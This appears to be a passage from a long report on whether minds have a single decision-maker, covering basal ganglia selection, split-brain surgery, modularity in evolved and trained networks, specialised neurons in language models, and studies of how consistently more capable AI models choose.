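The proposed switch works by removing inhibition. The output cells of the basal ganglia fire constantly, which inhibits the areas that movement commands have to pass through. Suppose a rat is eating when a shadow passes overhead. Its feeding and escape systems both send commands towards the muscles, with a copy to the basal ganglia. The strength of each copy represents how pressing the need is, which Redgrave and colleagues call its salience.

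If escape has the higher salience, its signal excites cells in the striatum, the main input area of the basal ganglia. Those cells inhibit the output cells that were blocking the escape command. Once these output cells stop firing, the command gets through and the rat runs. Neuroscientists call this release disinhibition. The output cells for feeding keep firing, or fire faster, so the feeding command stays blocked.

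Some of the evidence comes from animals in which the brake stays on for every action. They hardly move unless something very striking happens. Researchers have also used drugs to release the brake in a part of the rat brain that controls turning towards things. The rats seemed unable to resist turning towards whatever touched their whiskers and biting it if they could.

Prescott, Gonzalez and colleagues (2006), in *A robot model of the basal ganglia*, put a model of this circuit into a robot. The robot chose effectively between actions in a wide range of conditions. When several needs were very strong at once, its behaviour partly broke down, in ways that resembled the behaviour of animals with conflicting drives.

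Experiments on mice show that the basal ganglia can affect which action an animal chooses. *Multiple dynamic interactions from basal ganglia direct and indirect pathways mediate action selection* reports on mice that had learned a choice task. Changing the activity of the direct pathway, the route through the striatum that lifts inhibition on movement, shifted the mice's choices in proportion. The effect of a second, indirect pathway first rose and then fell as its activity increased, and it also depended on activity in the rest of the network.

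If Redgrave and colleagues are right, animals have unity of authority over much of their movement, because one structure settles many kinds of conflict. But that structure would need no goals or foresight, because it would only compare the strengths of signals, which evolution and learning have set. It would do much less than the planner in Brocas and Carrillo's models, which also draw on neuroscience. A closer comparison is Coase's department store, whose managers let the sections bid for floor space.

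A switch of this kind doesn't ensure sensible choices either. An animal that is about equally hungry and thirsty might take one bite, which makes thirst the stronger need, then walk to the water, take one sip and walk back. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that feedback prevents this by strengthening whichever action is under way.

People can walk and chew gum at once because different systems can control the legs and jaw. Preventing someone from walking forwards while looking backwards, however, requires a higher level of control. Redgrave and colleagues therefore expect selection at several levels, from general aims down to individual muscles, with much of it happening outside the basal ganglia.

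### Deciding when, but not what

Paul Cisek, a neuroscientist at the University of Montreal, thinks possible actions compete in the brain regions that would carry them out. Several regions influence the competition, and the animal acts when activity across these regions settles on one action. On this view, no separate part of the brain receives the options and picks one.

Thura, Cabana, Cisek and colleagues (2022) tested this idea on two monkeys in *Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions*. Fifteen tokens jumped from a central circle to one of two targets, one every fifth of a second. The monkey had to move a handle to the target that would end up with more tokens. For example, if four of the first five tokens have gone to the right-hand target, it has an 83% chance of winning. The monkey could wait for more evidence or guess early. Guessing early made the remaining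 tokens move faster, so the next chance of a reward came sooner.

Earlier work had suggested that animals commit themselves when

evidence × urgency ≥ threshold,

where urgency rises as time passes, whatever the evidence. If the threshold is 12, evidence of 4 is enough once urgency reaches 3, but evidence of 2 is not enough until urgency reaches 6.

Thura and colleagues recorded 736 neurons: 567 in two areas of the cortex that prepare and control movement, 62 in the prefrontal cortex, and 107 in the globus pallidus, which includes one of the output structures of the basal ganglia. They looked for patterns of activity that many neurons shared, and the four strongest explained 80% of the variation. These four matched the evidence, two aspects of urgency, and the change from deliberating to acting.

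| Region | Followed the evidence before the decision? | Followed rising urgency? |
|---|---|---|
| Movement areas of the cortex | Yes | Yes |
| Prefrontal cortex | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Globus pallidus | No | Yes |

The globus pallidus began to distinguish left from right only around the time of the decision. Thura and colleagues concluded that the prefrontal cortex supplies evidence and the basal ganglia supply urgency, while the choice emerges in the movement areas. They found no separate groups of neurons for deciding and for moving, and the same population seemed to do both. *Turning decisions into actions*, a commentary on the study, compares deliberation to crossing an open plain, where it is easy to change direction, and commitment to entering a narrow valley.

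The basal ganglia would then resemble a manager who sets the deadline but leaves the plan to the staff. This is still authority, and it would reduce one cost of bargaining, delay, because rising urgency stops a contest from going on too long. The review *The Urge to Decide and Act* (Carland, Thura and Cisek, 2019) adds that the same signal affects how vigorously an animal moves once it has decided. Dudman and Krakauer, in *The basal ganglia*, also treat the vigour of movement as central to what these structures do.

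The study is evidence against the idea that the globus pallidus weighs the options, and the difference between this region and the cortex remained when the researchers used equally small samples from every region. But both options in the task were reaches with the same arm, whereas Redgrave and colleagues were mainly concerned with conflicts between distant brain systems, such as those for feeding and escape. The basal ganglia might settle those conflicts while leaving the direction of a reach to the cortex. Thura and colleagues also did not record from the striatum, where the competing signals enter the basal ganglia.

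In their own model, the basal ganglia play some part in the choice. As one option gains a lead in the cortex, it biases the basal ganglia, which feed back and increase the lead. In support of this, the cortex moved towards commitment faster when neurons in the globus pallidus were beginning to favour one side. If the model is right, the whole loop makes the choice, and it makes little sense to ask which part was in charge.

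### Control without a controller

Choosing between two reaches is a simple problem. People also have to keep to a goal, ignore distractions and switch tasks, and psychologists call these abilities executive control. The term suggests an executive, which is usually placed somewhere in the prefrontal cortex.

In their review article *Control without controllers*, Eisenreich, Akaishi and Hayden (2016) argue that the brain may not have a central controller. They point to groups of insects and other social animals, in which individuals follow simple rules and the group behaves in an organised way without any member directing it. They suggest that large numbers of units in the brain similarly both do the work and control it.

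This would produce a single choice without a single authority, at least when the rules work well. The insects show that this is possible, but a brain could still be organised differently. Insects in a colony are separate animals with no shared nervous system, so they could not have a central switch of the kind Redgrave and colleagues describe.

One way to test whether brains choose actions centrally is to remove a supposed controller. *Cognitive control of behavior and hippocampal information processing without medial prefrontal cortex* (Park, O'Reilly Sparks and colleagues, 2025) reports that rats can exercise cognitive control without the medial prefrontal cortex, one of the main candidates. This counts against that region being an indispensable controller. It is weaker evidence against controllers in general, since another region might be the controller or take over after the damage.

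Researchers' wording may also affect what they find. Zhou, Ochsner and Bassett (2025), in *Neural dynamics of cognitive control*, examine how metaphors and cultural norms about power, morality and rationality have become mixed up with scientific definitions of control. Comparing brains to firms carries the same risk, because anyone who starts from a firm's hierarchy is likely to look for a part of the brain that acts as its chief executive.

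### Choice signals across the mouse brain

Most studies record from a few brain regions that researchers already suspect are important. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration between research groups in Europe and the United States, set out to record from almost the whole brain. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 139 mice in 12 laboratories.

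A pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a small wheel to bring it to the centre. A correct turn earned a drop of water. The pattern was sometimes faint or absent, but one side was correct 80% of the time for a stretch of trials, so a mouse could use recent experience to guess. The mice were right on 81% of all trials and 59% of those with no pattern.

The laboratories inserted 699 probes across 279 brain areas and recorded signals from 621,733 sources. Some were clusters of cells, and 75,708 met a strict standard for single neurons. The main analysis used 62,857 neurons from 201 regions.

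In the first tenth of a second after the pattern appeared, about 0.5% of neurons responded to which side it was on. In the last tenth of a second before the wheel moved, about 4% of neurons reflected which way the mouse would turn it, even after Meshulam and colleagues allowed for what the mouse had seen and expected. These neurons were in the cortex, basal ganglia, thalamus, midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum. The signals were generally stronger in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum than in the cortex, although most research on such decisions has concentrated on the cortex, basal ganglia and midbrain. The speed of the wheel could be read from activity in even more regions, 163 of the 201.

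Meshulam and colleagues say that their data rule out a model in which only a limited set of brain systems supports a given behaviour. They found that many systems are active when a mouse chooses, but acknowledge that they could not determine whether each system makes a specific contribution. In earlier experiments that they cite, silencing regions thought to be involved in a decision sometimes had little effect on behaviour.

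We would expect widespread signals even if a single structure made the choice. If a company's board decides in the morning to close a factory, by the afternoon the decision could be found in the emails of the legal, transport or personnel departments, though none of them made it. A tenth of a second is a long time for a brain, so a central selector could have passed its choice on to many regions before the wheel moved.

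Signals that predict a choice can also be widespread before a selector has made it. If the systems for turning left and right both send commands to a selector, the stronger command will usually win, so its strength will predict the choice. Similarly, the proposals from a company's departments would give some idea of what the board was about to decide.

Timing could help to separate causes from consequences. Some of the earliest choice signals appeared almost simultaneously in the thalamus and cortex. This is some evidence against a theory in which the basal ganglia choose first and then send the choice to other regions. It fits both a theory in which the basal ganglia compare commands from elsewhere and Cisek's view, so the map can't be used to choose between those two.

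In *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication underlying flexible sensorimotor sequences*, Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) recorded neural activity through 3,072 channels at once while mice performed complicated sequences of licks. They traced where and when signals about motor decisions emerged across more than 20 regions. Simultaneous recordings make it easier to work out the order of events, but a region that is active first may not cause what follows.

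A decisive test would have to interfere with the brain and compare several kinds of choice. Disrupting a central selector should disturb choices between eating and fleeing as well as choices between left and right, while disrupting one competitor should mainly weaken the action it supports. Unlike recordings, the experiments on the direct and indirect pathways changed what mice chose, but they used a single task. Disrupting a region that is only one of many influences on the choice could have produced the same result.

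### When surgeons cut the links

Surgery has provided a different kind of causal evidence. To control severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. If the halves normally reach decisions together by exchanging signals, the operation should make joint decisions much harder.

As Korsgaard noted, split-brain patients seem normal in everyday life. According to *Intrinsic organization of the corpus callosum*, Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga therefore had to devise tests that sent information to one hemisphere at a time. Each hemisphere sees the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people only the left can speak. When researchers showed one patient "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right, the patient reported seeing only "dog" but drew a fire with the left hand. Neither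 hemisphere combined the words into "hot dog".

Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, gave tests of this kind to four patients. Surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum in three of them (NR, TJ and LJ) and all but about a centimetre at the back in the fourth (BT). The table shows how many answers were correct.

| Task | BT (partial cut) | NR | TJ | LJ |
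|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show where a finger was touched, using the same hand | 10 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 26 of 26 | 3 of 4 |
| Show it on the other hand | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Name an object held in the right hand | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| Name an object held in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |
| Say how many fingers appear on the right | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | – |
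| Say how many fingers appear on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | – |

The three patients with complete cuts did well when one hemisphere could do the whole task and badly when the two had to share information. TJ said she could feel nothing in her left hand, yet she could use that hand to show exactly where someone had touched it. She struggled to arrange coloured blocks into patterns with her right hand and blamed her eyesight, then made most of the patterns quickly with her left.

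In these tests, each hemisphere responded without any part of the brain first combining what the two knew, so the patients lacked unity of authority over their answers. They probably keep much of their unity of choice in daily life because both hemispheres share a body and a history and usually see the same room. Two people with the same information and aims will often agree without either being in charge.

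The operation isn't a clean test of whether the brain has a central selector. Each hemisphere has its own basal ganglia, so in one sense the brain had two selectors before the operation. Both hemispheres also remain connected to the same brainstem, where another selector could keep the legs from receiving contradictory commands.

### How divided are split brains?

In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the traditional account of these patients. They tested two people with complete cuts, who could not compare a picture on the left with one on the right but could report that something had appeared, and where, on either side and with either hand. They concluded that the operation divides perception without creating two separate conscious minds. In this report's terms, they found that action can stay unified when perception is divided.

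Gazzaniga and the neurologist Lukas Volz replied that the hemispheres may be giving each other cues through the body, such as the tug on the neck that Korsgaard described. These cues could make the patient appear to have one mind even if the hemispheres work separately.

Bekir and colleagues argue that their results support the traditional account, since patients with complete cuts could not show with one hand where someone had touched the other. However, Gazzaniga and Volz co-wrote the study, and it did not repeat Pinto's main test. Its visual tasks required spoken answers, whereas Pinto's patients could also respond with either hand. Some scores rest on only three or four trials, and the patients' results differed. NR, for example, arranged the blocks correctly with both hands.

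Cueing would also be a form of coordination, whatever it implies about consciousness. The two hemispheres would be communicating through their shared body after losing their direct connection. This is slower and carries less information than a direct connection, so, by analogy with Coase's transaction costs, it makes agreement harder to reach. It could be enough for deciding where to walk but not for combining two words.

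### A centimetre of fibres

The more surprising result in the study is that BT passed all the tests of touch. Bekir and colleagues had expected him to fail. Anatomists had thought that different parts of the corpus callosum carry different kinds of information, and that the part BT still had, the splenium, mainly carries visual information.

Brain imaging is consistent with his behaviour. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues found that activity in the two hemispheres remained widely coordinated in patients whose corpus callosum was partially cut, even when only a centimetre of it was left. Complete cuts severely disrupted this coordination.

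Two parts of a brain can therefore work closely together through a much narrower connection than they normally have. This shows that unified behaviour does not require a unified structure. It also suggests that the argument for a central switch, which relies on counting links, may overstate how much wiring a brain needs to coordinate its parts directly. Even so, a centimetre of the corpus callosum contains a very large number of fibres.

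BT may have needed time to adapt. Bekir and colleagues first tested him almost six years after his operation, while some earlier patients with only the splenium left had failed certain tests within six months of theirs. Another of these patients may have kept less of the splenium than BT did, so there could also be a minimum size below which the remaining fibres cannot compensate for the lost ones.

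## Whether trained and evolved networks divide into modules

Surgery can show how much a brain depends on the links between its parts, but not why it has separate parts. Researchers can study why parts form in artificial neural networks, which are made of simple units joined by links of adjustable strength. They choose a task and how to reward success, then check whether the network has divided into parts that nobody designed.

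### Measuring modules

The usual measure of division is modularity, or *Q*. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, explains why it isn't enough to look for groups with few links between them. If every unit goes into one group, no links run between groups, but this tells us nothing about the network. *Q* therefore compares the links inside groups with the number expected if the links were placed at random and each unit kept as many as before:

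*Q* = Σ [*L*/*m* − (*d*/2*m*)²], summed over the groups,

where *m* is the number of links in the network, *L* the number inside a group, and *d* the number of link ends in that group.

If six units form two triangles, ABC and DEF, and one more link joins C to D, the network has 7 links. Each triangle has 3 of the links and 7 of the 14 link ends. Each triangle therefore contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or about 0.18, so *Q* is 0.36.

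| Grouping | Links inside groups | Expected by chance | *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC and DEF | 6 | 3.5 | 0.36 |
| ABD and CEF | 2 | 3.5 | −0.21 |
| All six together | 7 | 7 | 0 |

With two groups of equal size, *Q* cannot exceed 0.5.

Newman applied a method based on *Q* to the friendships in an American karate club that later split after a dispute, and it divided the members exactly as the dispute did. A *structural* module is a group of units with many links inside it and few to the rest of the network. It isn't always a *functional* module, which is a group that does a distinct job. Two branches of a company, for example, may seldom speak to each other and still do the same work. Researchers often test for functional modules by ablation, which means disabling some units and measuring which abilities suffer.

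### Goals that change

In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon showed that evolving networks can develop modules when their goals change. One of their tasks used an artificial retina with four pixels on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side counted as objects. A network had to detect either whether both sides contained an object or whether at least one side did. Kashtan and Alon evolved the networks by copying the most successful ones with random changes.

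When the goal stayed the same, the networks were not modular. When the goal kept switching between "both sides" and "either side", the networks developed modules and adapted faster to new goals. Both goals require the same two judgements, one about each side, so a modular network can keep those and change only how it combines them.

Alternating between targets doesn't produce modules in every simulation. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports that it produced none under any combination of parameters, even when only half of the target changed. The form of the mutations can also matter. In *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, modules evolved when mutations multiplied the strength of a link by a random number, but not when they added one, because multiplication tended to keep weak links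 close to zero.

Modules may also evolve without a changing environment. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* proposes that they evolve when an organism has to produce new patterns of gene activity in some conditions and keep its old ones in others. The cells of a leaf and a root, for example, need different patterns at the same time.

### A cost on connections

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested a simpler explanation, that modules are a side effect of selection for less wiring. They used the retina task with the goal fixed at "both sides". In one version, selection favoured only correct answers. In the other, it also favoured networks with shorter links, but only a quarter of the time. They ran each version 50 times, for 25,000 generations per run.

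| Median result, unless stated | Correct answers only | Correct answers and short links |
|---|---|---|
| *Q* | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Patterns judged correctly | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

The adaptation tests used only networks that already performed perfectly, so fewer initial mistakes cannot explain why the modular networks adapted faster. Penalising the number of links instead of their length had a similar effect. Without a penalty, selection did not favour modular networks, since many non-modular networks also solved the task perfectly. Making mutations remove links ten times as often as they added them was also not enough to produce modularity.

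However, a penalty on links also raised *Q* when the task could not be divided. In one version, a network had to detect whether any four of the eight pixels were on, which requires information from all of them. *Q* was lower than on the divisible task, but higher than without the penalty. A high *Q* can therefore reflect sparse wiring as well as a division of labour.

Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues ran similar simulations in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015) and found that a connection cost also produced modules within modules. Without the cost, networks did not become nested even when the task was nested. This supports Simon's view that complex systems tend to be nested, though for a different reason from the one in his parable of the watchmakers.

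### How far a connection is like a transaction

A connection cost is the closest thing in these simulations to a transaction cost. It covers building and maintaining a link, the energy for sending signals along it, and the delay before they arrive, all of which are separate from the work each part does. It most resembles the mundane transaction costs Langlois described, because it arises even if no part misleads another.

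The retina networks also fit Baldwin and Clark's account of where boundaries fall. Recognising an object requires many signals among the units that handle one side, but the rest of the network needs only a signal of whether the object is there, which, like the finished pot hook, is easy to pass on.

The parallel does not extend to the choice between market and firm, which was Coase's question. In the simulations, a link of a given length carries the same penalty whether it lies inside a module or between two modules, and there is no comparison of bargaining with command. The parts also have nothing to negotiate or enforce, because selection acts on the network as a whole.

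A connection cost could even favour a central selector, since Redgrave and colleagues also argued for one on the grounds that it needs fewer connections. Such a cost might therefore produce separate modules where parts have little to exchange, and a central selector where many parts conflict.

### What ordinary training produces

Engineers usually train networks by gradient descent rather than evolving them. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the links in whatever direction reduces errors. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) looked for structural modules in networks trained this way to classify pictures. For each cluster of units, they calculated the share of its total link strength that went to units outside the cluster, and added up these shares. In the example with two triangles, one link end in seven leads out of each triangle, so the total is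 2/7, or about 0.29. A lower total means the network is more clusterable.

A network can seem clusterable because some of its links are much stronger than others. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each network with copies whose link strengths they had shuffled. Large networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, were more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. Results for smaller networks depended on their design and training. Simple networks were more clusterable, relative to their shuffled copies, when they had to combine information from two different pictures than when they were shown two pictures of the same kind.

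Being more clusterable than a shuffled copy is a low standard. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) reports that every network trained on pictures of clothing was more clusterable than all 320 of its shuffled copies, but only one in ten networks trained on a more varied collection of photographs was. Even the clusterable networks were still "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

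In 2023, Jascha Achterberg and colleagues gave each unit in a network a position in space and penalised long links during training. The networks became modular, and units with similar functions ended up near one another, as they often do in the brains of primates. But single units still responded to more than one kind of information, so the networks had not divided into parts with one job each.

*Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* extends this approach by using the real arrangement of regions in the human brain. Only networks with a spatial layout predicted the brain activity recorded by scanners. The effects of the layout appeared early in training, then partly faded as the networks learned the task. This suggests that good performance sometimes requires connections that a purely economical design would leave out.

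### Separate parts with the same job

A wiring diagram would be enough to find the functional parts of a mind if structural modules always had separate functions. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) tested whether they do, using a network of two modules that each received a different handwritten digit. The network had to output the first digit if both were odd or both were even, and the second digit otherwise. Each module could therefore recognise its own digit and send the other only whether it was odd or even.

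Béna and Goodman varied the number of links between the modules. Each module had 100 units, so there could be up to 10,000 links in each direction. If *p* is the proportion of these links that exist, then

*Q* = (1 − *p*) / (2 × (1 + *p*)).

With about 1,800 links in each direction, *Q* is 0.35, almost the same as for the two triangles, yet the modules specialised little or not at all. By two of the three measures, they began to specialise only when *Q* rose above 0.49, with fewer than about 100 links in each direction. The modules needed to exchange only one piece of information, but more links allowed each to do part of the other's task.

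In a later version with smaller modules, Béna and Goodman (2025) found that specialisation also depended on the task and the available resources (*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*). The modules specialised less when the two digits were often the same, because one digit was a good clue to the other. They specialised more when they had few units or few links between them, because neither could then easily do the whole task. Specialisation could also change from moment to moment, and when the modules had many links, it fell sharply as soon as they began to communicate.

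*Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* reports a similar result for a memory task with two independent channels. Units responded to a mixture of both channels unless training also discouraged two groups of units from carrying the same information.

These networks were small and their tasks were simple, and a larger network may benefit more from keeping different jobs separate. But they raise the possibility that when communication between the parts of a mind becomes easier, the parts stop being separate, rather than bargaining more successfully or submitting to an arbiter. Theories of internal bargaining tend to overlook this possibility.

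### Specialised units in language models

Large language models are trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in large amounts of text. Training normally includes no penalty for using more connections, so the experiments with small networks might lead us to expect different functions to be thoroughly mixed together. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found considerable specialisation instead.

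They tested six models on 46 tasks involving language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each problem had two versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated the importance of each unit, or neuron, as

(activity in the first version − activity in the second) × effect of a small change in activity on the answer.

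Han and colleagues then took the most important 0.1% of neurons for each task. Two tasks of the same kind shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and two tasks of different kinds shared 3.0%. To test whether the neurons mattered, they replaced the neurons' activity with the activity from the other version of the problem. This reduced accuracy by an average of 25.9% on other tasks of the same kind and by 2.5% on tasks of different kinds.

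| Neurons disrupted | Loss on other tasks of the same kind | Loss on tasks of different kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The four kinds of task were chosen to match four networks in the human brain, although many of the individual tasks haven't been tested in brain scanners. GPT-2, a much weaker model that could not do the reasoning tasks, separated only language from everything else, so differences in vocabulary are less likely to explain the results. The GPT-2 result doesn't show that models keep becoming more modular as they improve, because a model that can't reason has no reasoning neurons to separate.

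Han and colleagues suggest that specialisation prevents interference. To predict the last words of a detective novel, a model may have to reason about alibis, motives and the path of a bullet at once. If the same neurons handled all three, their signals could interfere, and learning more about bullets could damage what the model had learned about motives. Modules may therefore have an advantage even without a penalty on connections.

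These are functional modules. The neurons for different kinds of reasoning lie largely in the same layers of the model, and Han and colleagues did not measure whether the links between them are weak. Their method could also miss neurons that every task needs, because a neuron that is equally active for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16 gets a score of zero, however much the model depends on it.

Other experiments have found similar shared components. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) reports that disabling a small core shared by several languages raised a measure of prediction error by a factor of hundreds, thousands or more, while disabling the parts specific to one language did more selective damage. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) gives evidence from 20 models that reasoning about other people's beliefs and working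 out what a speaker means depend partly on the same units.

How specialised a model appears depends partly on how many units researchers disable. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), disabling the 0.5% of units most involved in grammar reduced performance by 5.34%, compared with 0.97% for units chosen at random. With 5% disabled, the losses were 15.17% and 12.72%, so most of the damage would have happened whichever units were chosen. Han and colleagues, however, found a consistent pattern across the thresholds they tried.

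A neuron's activity also doesn't prove that a model needs it. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) describes conflicting results for neurons that respond mainly to one language. In one study, disabling them harmed the model's performance in that language, but in another, direct intervention showed that they were hardly specific to it. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) adapts tests designed for people with language disorders to language models. It identifies separate circuits for different language functions, but finds that damaging them causes highly entangled impairments.

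These studies suggest that language models contain small groups of neurons with fairly specific functions, but that different tasks share much of the rest of the network. This is less separation than the modular view of the mind requires for conflicts to stay local.

### Experts that share their subjects

Some language models are divided into parts from the start. A *mixture-of-experts* model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each word or piece of a word to only a few of them. Designers do this mainly to save computation. Researchers have disagreed about whether experts specialise by subject, such as medicine or law, or the router mostly responds to individual words.

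Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found partial support for both accounts when they examined the neurons inside the experts. In six models, they selected the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most to each kind of text, such as mathematics, medicine or code. The sets selected for two samples of the same kind of text shared 58–74% of their neurons, while sets for different kinds shared 15–24%. Randomly selected sets would share about 6%.

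The neurons for one subject were concentrated in certain experts, but those experts also contained neurons for other subjects. Most of a subject's traffic may therefore go to certain experts without any of them being a module for that subject. In the six models, experts with an unusually large share of a subject's neurons received 4 to 26 percentage points more of the traffic from that subject than from others.

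Which neurons were most important depended on the task's format as well as its subject. Multiple-choice questions and tasks requiring written answers shared only about 35% of their most important neurons, even when the subject or language was the same. Samples with the same format shared 61–67% on average.

The text that the router sends to an expert may also not show what the expert does with it. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) therefore measures both the words that an expert receives and the words that its output makes more likely. An expert on medicine should receive mostly medical text and make medical words more likely.

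A small change in training can make groups of experts specialise more clearly by subject. In *EMO* (2026), the router chooses a limited pool of experts for each document, and every word in the document must use experts from that pool. Since a document usually has one subject, the groups specialise by subject without anyone labelling the text. Like Clune and colleagues' penalty on links, this encourages modules by restricting which parts can work together.

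### Modules without goals

None of these modules needs goals of its own. Training adjusts the neurons that do arithmetic by the same measure of success as every other neuron and does not reward them for being given more sums, so they lack the separate interests that would make them subagents. Selection in the retina experiments likewise acted on whole networks, so the left module could not benefit at the expense of the right.

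A modular network can also have something like an arbiter. In one of Béna and Goodman's designs, each module produced its own answer, and the network used the one with the stronger signal. Training often gave one module the authority to decide while the other supplied information, even though both had the same objective and the designers had given neither priority. The deciding module had to recognise both digits, so it was less specialised. The modules specialised more when they fed into a shared output instead.

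The router in a mixture-of-experts model controls which experts process each word and how much weight their outputs receive. This differs from the authority to settle disputes, because the router has no conflicting drives to reconcile.

Ablation could help distinguish an arbiter from other shared machinery. Disabling either might harm many abilities, as damage to the shared core of a multilingual model does. But disabling an arbiter should do much more harm when parts of the network favour different answers than when they agree. Disabling machinery that every task needs, such as that for recognising words, should do harm in both cases.

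## Whether more capable AI systems behave more like a single agent

A mind can contain specialised parts and still choose consistently, so the modules found inside language models don't show whether the models behave like single agents. The models' choices are better evidence. If Wentworth and Lorell's contract argument is right, more capable minds will choose more consistently, whereas on the coalition view some conflicts will persist. Researchers can test this difference by asking language models of very different ability the same questions.

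### Preferences that fit a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot. They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would count as having no preference. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², chosen so that the formula

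P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

matched the model's choices as closely as possible. Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If a parrot has an average utility of 2 and a goldfish 1, each with a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the parrot 84% of the time.

The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Larger models also had fewer cycles in their preferences. Random choices among three options would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, but the largest models' choices did so less than 1% of the time. Larger models came closer to valuing each gamble at the average utility of its possible results. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the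 time.

These results support the prediction that unity of choice increases with capability, but they are weaker evidence that preferences become complete. The models had to answer "A" or "B", so they couldn't decline to choose. According to Thornley, a sign of a preference gap is that a small improvement to one option doesn't settle the choice. The formula can fit this pattern with a large variance, which keeps the choice close to 50–50 after the improvement, so a good fit doesn't rule out gaps.

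The consistency may also come from training data rather than from bargaining between subagents. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models resembled one another, and suggested that this was because the models had learned from much of the same text. A model that has learned which outcomes people usually favour could give consistent answers without ever having had separate drives to reconcile.

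They also tested how models value delayed payments, offering them $1,000 now or another sum up to five years later. They left out models whose answers were too erratic to show a pattern. Among the rest, the larger the model, the better a hyperbola fitted its answers and the worse an exponential curve did. In Ainslie's theory, hyperbolic discounting makes people abandon their earlier plans. A large model could therefore rank outcomes consistently today and still choose differently later. The experiment didn't test this, because one of the two payments was always immediate.

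### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), an AI researcher, proposed that more intelligent agents behave less coherently, which he called the hot mess theory of intelligence. He asked one group of people to rank AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence, and another group to rank them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* points out that he sent the survey to his friends, and judges his arguments too weak to support his conclusions. The survey also combined different ideas of coherence by asking both how well a single utility function explained an entity's behaviour and how far the entity undermined itself. A large company, for example, may pursue many more goals than a thermostat without those goals conflicting.

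Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements of how AI models fail. They divided error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose a buyer asks an AI system four times to order 10 chairs. Bias is the distance between the average order and 10. Variance is the average squared distance between each order and the average order.

| Chairs ordered | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share of error from variance |
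|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 13, 13, 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 10, 14, 10, 14 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| 7, 13, 7, 13 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |

The system in the top row behaves as if it wanted 13 chairs, while the one in the bottom row doesn't seem to aim at any particular wrong number. Hägele and colleagues call the share in the last column error-incoherence. They measured it by giving models each problem at least 30 times. The problems included science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety.

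Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Difficulty doesn't fully explain this, although problems that take longer are usually harder. When Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same problem, the longer attempts had higher error-incoherence even though they were about as successful as the shorter ones.

The results for model size were mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors of both kinds. Their error-incoherence fell on easy questions and rose on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a program that moves in steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which means they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

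Averaging several answers to the same question reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers, so an average of 32 had about one thirty-second of the variance of a single answer. A group of copies that pools its answers can therefore be more consistent than any of its members, even without an arbiter. Actions are harder to average, because an agent that has deleted a file usually can't try again.

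### What the variance leaves out

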